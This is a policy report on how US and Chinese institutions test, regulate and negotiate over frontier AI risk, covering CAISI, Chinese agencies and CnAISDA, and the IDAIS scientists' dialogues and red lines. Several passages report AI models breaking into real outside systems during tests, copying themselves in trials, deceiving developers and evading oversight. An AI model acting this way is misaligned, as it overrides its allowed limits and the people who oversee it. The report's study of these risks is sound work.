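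Other parts of the government look at other risks. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help with nuclear or radiological weapons. This work has produced filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and the developers' industry group is sharing them with other companies. It shows that an agency with deep expertise in a weapon can run secret tests of AI models without taking charge of all AI policy. The June order creates no equivalent for biology.

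### CAISI tests and others decide

CAISI was the obvious choice to run a broader process, since it knew the leading developers and its work covers biological as well as cyber risks, but it was in trouble before the order. In April, the same month as the Mythos announcement, the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, and the Commerce Department then turned to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official. On 5 May the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. By 11 May the announcement was gone from its website, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

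In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. The White House did not explain the instruction, saying only that many agencies were working together on the president's AI agenda. One possible justification is that public scores on civilian tests could give clues to where the secret threshold lies. Some officials said the instruction came because Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing.

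The pause lasted longer than the 60 days the order allowed for setting up the process. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, reports that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

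On cyber risk, the order narrows the expertise-authority gap, because the NSA knows a lot about hacking and its director now has a formal decision to make. But that decision only labels a model. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau took a model off the market in June, acting on a company's report before the classified tests could have been ready. CAISI is in the same department. Transformer criticised the action as arbitrary because it relied on no formal test or agreed threshold.

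The agencies that gained authority also have weaknesses. The Brennan Center notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risk as a whole. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI proposed a simpler arrangement on the day Trump signed the order, with compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, along with independent audits. The Decoder observes that this would also suit a large company facing cheap Chinese competitors.

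### What the summer's incidents added in Congress

The discussion among lawmakers shifted from misuse towards loss of control after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Mythos Preview had shown what a person could do with a powerful model, but in the new cases the models had attacked systems that nobody meant them to attack. The June order did little to address such cases. A classified test of a model's hacking ability would not have revealed a mistakenly open internet connection in a company's own test, and the provision on prosecution was written for cases with a human culprit.

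Congressional questions became more specific. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a letter from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, to OpenAI's chief executive. In it, Hawley announced plans for a subcommittee investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and asked 16 questions about the attack and the company's response. Hawley called the test reckless and objected that OpenAI had reportedly failed to contain the damage once it knew about the attack. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and a researcher who had helped investigate the break-in.

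The incidents also strengthened the argument for compulsory reporting. LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary reports from companies had been insufficient, and asked for powers to investigate serious incidents and for more information about how developers use models internally. Legislators can write these requests into law, and they address the stage at which the summer's failures occurred.

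They weren't the only influence on Congress. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, whose parties rarely agree on technology, were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse cites people close to the talks who said the senators were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Coxon's warning was about the future, like ControlAI's arguments, but it came from an insider who had given up his job, and while the break-ins were in the news.

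The executive branch again acted first, and again by agreement with companies. Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies on 29 September (Schildkraut 2026, *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*). In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the Cato Institute complains that the industry's new commitments name no agency to judge whether companies keep them and set no thresholds for failure. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a new White House task force on superintelligence, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

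Some House Democrats want a select committee on AI with the power to compel testimony, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is reportedly open to it. LaCasse expects resistance from Democrats on committees that already oversee some aspects of AI.

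## Which Chinese bodies decide, regulate, test and advise

In China, too, the organisations that can test AI models are separate from those that can act on the results. At least eight ministries and national agencies have a say in AI policy, and Communist Party committees rank above them. A foreigner with a warning needs to find someone who can understand it, has the power to act on it and will agree to a meeting, and few people in Beijing fit all three criteria.

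Sheehan mapped these bodies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. He warns that parts of his map are informed speculation, because rivalries between Chinese agencies and officials are very hard to understand from outside. He has also never been a diplomat or arranged official talks. The United States can't pick its counterparts on its own, because China will negotiate over who attends on both sides.

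### Party leaders and their commissions

The Party holds the real power over the Chinese state. Ministries belong to the State Council, China's cabinet, but also answer to party commissions. Each commission is a committee of senior leaders that sets policy for one field. An existing agency often serves as a commission's office and does its daily work. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI services, is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

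Leaders at this level approve policy direction and seldom deal with regulatory detail. The State Council issued the 2017 national AI plan and the 2025 AI+ plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Almost all AI regulations came from the agencies below it.

According to Asia Society, Xi Jinping has divided responsibility for AI among several senior colleagues. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, chairs the cyberspace commission. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, chairs the commission on science and technology. Another vice premier, He Lifeng, handles economic talks with the United States and keeps strong ties to the planning agency he used to run. A third, Zhang Guoqing, oversees industry. Foreign researchers will rarely brief any of these men, so it matters which agencies they listen to. Asia Society expects warnings about AI from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to reach the top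 leadership quickly, because Cai directly oversees it.

Scientists sometimes brief the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people who lead the Party. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed it on AI in April 2025, warned at a Shanghai conference three months later that self-improving AI systems could lead to a loss of control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that the Politburo's official summary of the April meeting mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Outsiders don't know whether Zheng also warned the Politburo about a loss of control.

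### The agencies that do the work

The table combines Sheehan's map with Asia Society's. The last column follows Sheehan's advice on topics, except in the bottom row, where he offers none.

| Body | What it can decide | What it knows best | What an outsider could usefully raise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAC | Binding rules on AI services, including compulsory registration and testing | Control of online content and, increasingly, cyber risks and AI agents | Which dangers compulsory tests should cover |
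| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic plans and funding. It also coordinates other ministries on AI | Computing infrastructure and industrial policy | How China balances AI development with safety |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funding for major research projects | Scientific research, on which it advises top leaders | Where AI is heading and its long-term effects |
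| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry standards. It also co-signs the CAC's AI rules | How companies use AI, and how to test it | Standards for AI in real products |
| Foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control | AI policy within the foreign ministry, but not in other ministries | Diplomacy. It needs outside experts on the technology | International agreements on AI |
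| Security ministries and the military | Enforcement of network security, intelligence work and military uses of AI | Cyberattack and cyber defence | Accidents that could look like attacks, probably through the foreign ministry |

Unlike CAISI, the CAC can make companies register their AI models and test them before release. For most of the past five years it has used this power mainly to stop models from producing politically unwelcome content. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Over the past two years or so, the CAC and the bodies beneath it have begun to cover psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents.

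Two of those bodies, TC260 and CNCERT, do much of the technical work. TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and CNCERT coordinates cybersecurity. In September 2025 they published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks that includes loss of control. A new TC260 working group is turning the framework into technical standards.

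Documents from TC260 are not necessarily binding. China Daily reported that the committee's May 2026 guidelines on AI ethics and safety are a "principle-based and reference technical document". By contrast, the ban on AI partners for minors, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, is part of a binding regulation. A foreigner who learns that TC260 has written about a catastrophic risk should ask whether companies must test for it before releasing a model.

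Sheehan thinks the CAC could lead a working group on compulsory testing but is unlikely to be chosen to lead a whole delegation. It deals mostly with domestic matters and, as far as he knows, has little experience discussing technical questions with foreign officials. The CAC hosts the World Internet Conference, which gives outsiders one way to engage with it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that an AI safety group at the conference proposed a framework in November 2025 for managing frontier risks, with the United Nations at its centre.

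The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, had little to do with AI policy until ChatGPT appeared and Chinese leaders became alarmed at how far behind the United States they were. They then apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate the ministries' work on AI, but never announced this. Sheehan has heard, but cannot confirm, that one of its vice chairs leads a cross-government working group. The NDRC has also been the second signatory on important AI regulations since mid-2023, which is a more visible sign of its role.

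Sheehan considers the NDRC the best counterpart for a broad conversation and a logical choice to lead a delegation. Asia Society is less enthusiastic, because the NDRC is not primarily a technical agency and concentrates on data centres and industrial policy rather than the safety of frontier models. Both can be right, since the NDRC would know how much economic growth China might give up for a safety rule but would be a poor audience for a talk on how models behave when they detect a test. Some officials in its system do discuss safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in 2026 the head of the National Data Administration, which is under the NDRC, said a good AI agent should be an "honest risk communicator".

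The science ministry led much of China's early work on AI, and its expert committees wrote ethical principles that still influence official documents. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has served as the office of the Party's science and technology commission and played a smaller part in regulation. MIIT took the lead when principles for ethics reviews became a final regulation in 2025. People in China have told Sheehan that the science ministry is now supposed to resemble the White House's science policy office. It is therefore a good place to explain what AI systems might be able to do in five years, but not to ask for a new rule on chatbots.

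MIIT is useful partly for the research bodies beneath it. The best known is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which writes standards and tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) says the academy invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies that expect a bad result can presumably choose not to register.

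The Department of Arms Control coordinates the foreign ministry's work on AI. Its head, Sun Xiaobo, led the Chinese side in the first official AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. A year earlier the ministry had put its North America department in charge of AI talks with the United States, and Sheehan regards the move to the arms control department as an improvement. But the ministry lacks the rank, money and technical staff to direct the NDRC, the CAC or the army, and it depends heavily on think tanks, above all Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The ministry can promise to pass on a warning about an AI model, but other agencies would have to assess it and decide what to do.

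Outsiders know least about the security services and the military. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security rules, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in tests related to cyber vulnerabilities. Since 2018, the military's science and technology commission has run groups that watch for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. These organisations would probably help decide whether an accidental break-in by an American AI model was an attack, but foreign safety researchers have little chance to explain to them beforehand how such accidents happen.

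### The people foreigners can meet

According to Sheehan, the people throughout the system who are best placed to talk to Americans often have no real power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. A Tsinghua professor, for example, may understand loss of control very well but have no authority over any company. The CAC has that authority, but few foreigners in AI safety are likely to know anyone who works there.

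Well-informed contacts can also be wrong about what the government intends. In July 2026 heads of Chinese AI laboratories told visitors that the government was not pressuring them to stop releasing their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a model. But press reports that month said officials were considering limits on exporting advanced models. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, could not tell whether the companies were uninformed, the government was divided or the plan was narrower than the reports suggested.

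Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes a draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October. It would ban the export of AI systems with a high success rate at tasks such as running malicious code, escaping from closed test environments and copying themselves. A frontier model would need an export licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, had used at least 10²⁶ operations in training or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The draft would also give the science ministry a more direct part in controlling AI models than Sheehan had described that summer. The laboratory heads may have told the truth as they knew it, but a visitor who relied on them would have missed the draft, which appeared three months later.

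Unofficial contacts are still worth having because some of them advise people with power. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chairs an expert committee on AI governance that has worked for the science ministry, and his institute supplies ideas to the foreign ministry. Foreign scientists occasionally meet officials directly, as Geoffrey Hinton did privately during the July 2025 Shanghai conference. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American policy specialists went to China two weeks before the presidents met in May 2026 to argue that loss of control was a shared danger. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much influence such arguments have.

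It is also hard to know which subjects Chinese officials will be willing to discuss. In July 2026 Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" still meant mainly security and control of information. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far, and that joint work against misuse in cyber, biology and chemistry had better prospects. By 10 September, however, China's AI regulator had itself raised loss of control and biological risks from AI, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem, a view she sets out in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. If she is right, outsiders would do better to propose a shared test than to ask Chinese laboratories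 to slow down.

### Invitations to Bletchley and Paris

Foreign governments have some influence over whom China sends to international AI meetings. Britain invited China to its November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park despite fierce opposition. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders believed the invitation had come at the last minute. They sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI scientist, with a group of academics. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

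China received an early invitation, at the level of national leaders, to the Paris summit in February 2025. It sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member who far outranked Wu. Asia Society mentions a science vice minister as China's representative, who may have been in the same delegation.

The early invitation may not explain why China sent a more powerful guest to Paris, because other things had changed as well. The Paris organisers had moved the emphasis away from safety, and Zhang oversees MIIT, the ministry for industrial uses of AI. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January had also made AI more urgent for China's leaders. A more senior guest is also not always better, since a former AI scientist could follow a technical argument about loss of control, while a vice premier could do more to get a decision carried out in Beijing.

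### How China came to have a safety institute

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which followed the one at Bletchley, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. Chinese representatives attended, but China did not join the agreement. When the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November, the network had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Individual Chinese experts came to some sessions.

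DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists possible reasons for China's absence. Chinese officials might have moved too slowly, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded countries, or Beijing might have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. Part of the answer, according to Sheehan, is that foreign specialists in AI policy had told China it would need its own institute even to be considered.

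At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers responded warmly to remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark and said they would welcome a Chinese AI safety institute. In July the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as encouragement. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese AI safety institute.

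Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was especially active. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a speech at the United Nations in September, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name the official body later used. Meanwhile, government agencies competed to own the new institute.

The government settled on an association of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which let it avoid choosing one over the others. The association held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris summit. China had now met the condition for a seat in the network, but the seat was becoming less valuable because the American government, which had hosted the network's first meeting, was losing interest in AI safety. Vice President JD Vance told the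 summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the founding director of the American institute had already resigned.

### Eight members and their leading figures

Two of CnAISDA's eight members are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four do research: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, are under MIIT.

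Singer and colleagues were surprised by the last of these because the centre has little record in AI. It supports industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and does testing for the military industry. They suggest that it either provides administrative support or represents development interests in a group whose other members are concerned about safety.

Tsinghua is the hub, and CnAISDA uses its address and telephone number. Andrew Yao, who leads Tsinghua's College of AI, gives the association scientific authority. Xi once sent him a public letter of praise. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao described AI as a new species and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Unlike any foreign campaigner, he can say this in China without being dismissed as an outsider.

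Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, contributes knowledge of government. In 2021 the science ministry's expert body, which he chaired, published principles calling for AI always to remain under human control. He also runs an international master's programme at Tsinghua, so he is easier for foreigners to meet than most people with comparable access.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, announced CnAISDA in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper, though she does not appear on its website. She now heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which talks to American think tanks about AI and national security. In her newspaper article, she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about models with freely available weights. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. She was still arguing for cooperation on catastrophic risks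 at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Zeng's institution is a member of the association, but the separate Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which he directs, is not. He has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He also sits on the national expert committee that Xue chairs, so he has a role in domestic policy as well as an international reputation.

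### What CnAISDA can do

CnAISDA describes itself as representing China in exchanges with AI safety institutes abroad. It hosts meetings, publishes proposals and gives foreigners a point of contact. It does not test models itself and has no known power to make a company hand one over. In 2025, Singer and colleagues found no evidence that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time employees and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English.

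CnAISDA's relationship to the government is uncertain. Sheehan and others have heard that it comes under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that an NDRC official has publicly confirmed the government's backing. CnAISDA is therefore more than a private group of professors, but this backing does not mean that its leaders can commit China to anything.

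CnAISDA's wording changes with the audience. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. The more important difference is in its founding proposals, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages. In English, CnAISDA asks scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, it asks for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Setting a threshold means specifying in advance what would trigger a warning, which the Chinese text leaves open. An official who read only the English would think these institutions had endorsed something more precise than what they told their Chinese readers.

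Foreign governments can also limit what the association achieves. In March 2025 the United States put one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which restricts named organisations' access to American technology. AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage technical exchange, although it does not forbid conversation. In June 2026 Asia Society wrote that American officials, including those from CAISI, had still not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

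### A serious start or a diplomatic front

Singer and colleagues believe the experts behind CnAISDA are sincere, but that the government probably backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. There were strong reasons for scepticism in 2025. At that year's Shanghai conference, Chinese companies' 2024 safety pledge was reissued under CnAISDA's name with slightly more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was no longer among the signatories. In an AI Frontiers article, the same three researchers added that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the separate international commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance by companies elsewhere was also patchy.

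CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it held a closed session for more than 70 people at the Shanghai conference. The audience included delegates from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion". Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a model for judging how mature an organisation's safety work is. The discussion was more technical than a front organisation would need, but all the named speakers came from Tsinghua or the Shanghai laboratory and presented work that their own institutions could have done without CnAISDA.

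Paul Triolo, who attended the conference and wrote part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, thinks China is building a network of specialised institutes and that foreigners have been wrong to look for a single one. The Shanghai laboratory develops tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to fit them into governance. The laboratory also trains large models, so its staff understand how the models work internally better than people who can only send them questions. In 2025 it published evaluations of frontier risks that used software from Britain's institute.

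Even on this more generous view, the network has a large gap. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could legally demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affected whether regulators approved one. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might have to judge. The CAC can require tests, but its compulsory testing grew out of content control. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that work on a broader state-led benchmark had begun by July 2026, though the concerns it addresses include data leaks and hallucinations, which are far from catastrophic.

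Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference is the best evidence that concern has spread beyond the experts. He referred to "loss of control", and DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* says this is the first time he is known to have used the term about AI specifically. DigiChina cautions that the speech doesn't show that Chinese leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way Western researchers do. It also doesn't show that CnAISDA persuaded him, since Chinese scientists have other routes to the leadership.

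In the same speech, according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi praised a much larger diplomatic project, the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding members include no major Western democracy, and its work centres on training and infrastructure for developing countries. CnAISDA remains useful for Western governments and scientists who want to discuss frontier risks, because they are unlikely to do so through that organisation.

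On the evidence up to July 2026, CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic body, though several of its members do serious work on safety. A foreign government can use it to find people who know how to test a model, but would have to take any request for compulsory tests to the CAC. The clearest sign of a change would be a rule that let a member examine a model before release and required the CAC to consider its findings.

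## Scientists' dialogues between China and the West

Several of CnAISDA's leading figures were meeting foreign scientists before the association existed. The main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four computer scientists started in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings. Participants don't represent their governments, so these are Track II talks. Every meeting has produced a joint statement. According to the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, scientists presented the statements from Beijing and Shanghai to senior Chinese officials.

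### Five meetings

| Meeting | Danger the signatories stressed | Main requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Misuse now, loss of control later | Compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, outside audits, and a third of AI research spending on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Five red lines for AI systems |
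| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe for which no country is ready | National authorities for AI emergencies, proof of safety before release, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Models that deceive their developers and escape control | Compulsory safety testing, red lines that others can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Legally required testing before release, limits on access, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

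The Ditchley statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), recommended that anyone running a system that crossed a red line should have to shut it down at once, along with all its copies. It didn't define any red lines. The Beijing meeting produced five, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

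- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No AI system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
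- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Words like "unduly" and "substantially" probably made agreement easier, but someone still has to decide what they mean in a test. The signatories did put the burden of proof on developers, whereas the International AI Safety Report leaves governments to decide who should bear it.

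The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), added a procedure under which a model below an "early-warning threshold" of capability would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The signatories also asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities.

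In Shanghai the participants argued that some existing models had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine human control. The London meeting, which opened ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, focused on misuse. The signatories noted, much as Anthropic had, that AI could find flaws in every major operating system and browser. They predicted that non-state actors with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published the full statement, which mentions loss of control only near the end, as a later danger. The London signatories also described systems that could do in hours what had taken specialists weeks. The Beijing signatories had drawn a red line at autonomous cyberattacks two years earlier, but no government had been obliged to respond as AI approached it.

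The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show that Chinese participation grew after the Ditchley meeting. Four of the 19 signatories there came from Chinese institutions, compared with 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. The Beijing signatories included the head of the AI developer Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research.

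### Following one red line

The red line on self-copying has a counterpart in export rules that two Chinese ministries proposed in October 2026. The proposed rules cover AI systems that often succeed in copying themselves.

Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Venice statement, which told developers to respect red lines like those drawn in Beijing. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Xudong Pan, a member of the team, signed the Shanghai statement seven months later. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication and six other dangers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that researchers then tested 18 models against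 these red lines and indicators.

The dialogues probably influenced the laboratory, since their people and vocabulary overlap. But the laboratory could also have taken the idea directly from Western research. In October 2023, five months before the Beijing meeting, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) already described self-proliferation as an ability that safety tests should look for.

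The evidence shows only that the ministries' draft export rule is similar to what the scientists proposed. The draft also has a different purpose. The scientists wanted nobody to have a system that could copy itself without permission, but the rule would only stop such a system from leaving China, and a Chinese company could still build one.

Similar wording is weak evidence because official American and Chinese texts often resemble each other anyway. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents collected by April 2024 and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Some official Chinese positions are also as old as the dialogues. In October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry expressed support for discussing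 an international institution to govern AI, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

A policy can resemble a scientists' statement without having been influenced by it. The London statement's signatories asked for capability thresholds, tests before release and early access for defenders. About six weeks later, President Trump signed an order that provided for all three on a voluntary basis, but the order's history points to Anthropic's announcement and bargaining with industry rather than to the scientists. To show influence, a researcher would need something like an official's account of where a clause came from, or unusual wording that appeared first in a scientists' statement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, so international officials have at least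 read them.

### The nuclear weapons scientists

The closest precedent with a known outcome is the contact between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists. In 1988 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began regular arms control talks with a group of Chinese scientists, some of them from the weapons programme. In the mid-1990s three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began working directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on verifying arms control agreements. In Beijing in July 1998, the two sides demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material.

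The laboratory programme ended the following year. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American warheads. The same month an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China suspended official arms control talks.

It remained unclear how much the exchanges had leaked, but their opponents were able to end them without proof of a leak. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. They said China had also drawn on contacts with scientists, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and that they could not determine how much each source had contributed. In December, scholars at Stanford University criticised the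 Cox Report for factual errors and unjustified conclusions. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts of mishandling secrets. He spent about nine months in jail before they dropped all but one, and the judge apologised to him.

The American side also gained information. Danny Stillman, who had run intelligence work at Los Alamos, toured Chinese nuclear weapons sites in the 1990s and learned a good deal about a programme few foreigners had seen.

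Scholars disagree about whether these contacts changed Chinese policy. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, stopped nuclear testing in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September, but has never ratified it. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, distinguished learning, in which officials change their beliefs, from adaptation, in which they change only their tactics. In a 1996 article he found more evidence of adaptation than of learning. In *Social States* (2008) he argued that China signed the test ban largely out of concern for its international standing. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), put more weight on pressure and incentives from the US government.

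Both also describe how foreign contacts helped a community of Chinese arms control specialists grow. The contacts therefore probably mattered most by preparing people to explain an agreement to China's leaders once those leaders had their own reasons to want one. AI scientists could have the same kind of influence. A definition of self-replication that experts from both sides had already discussed would save time if the two governments decided to negotiate, even if it hadn't influenced that decision.

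Earlier contact can also make practical help possible. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. RAND attributes this partly to a history of contact between experts, and reports that the lack of such contact later impeded similar cooperation with China. The two academies' dialogue outlived the laboratory programme and in 2008 produced an English–Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms.

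### What scientists can discuss without giving too much away

AI safety research is harder to separate from sensitive technology than a lock on a warhead is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This can make a model more polite or useful, but RAND points out that it can also teach a model Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train hackers' AI. Even research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of advanced chips.

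*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, lists subjects where discussion seems unlikely to leak much. The table combines these recommendations with RAND's.

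| Subject | Main concern | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting, risk management and red lines | Little technical detail to leak | RAND and IAPS recommend discussing them |
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Hidden flaws in jointly built tools | Bucknall and colleagues consider research on this particularly suitable |
| Tests of whether a model can evade oversight | A developer could train a model on the test | IAPS would share technical details |
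| Tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons | Secret knowledge about weapons | Bucknall and colleagues warn about leaks |
| Training from human feedback | Makes models more useful as well as safer | RAND warns that it has both kinds of use |

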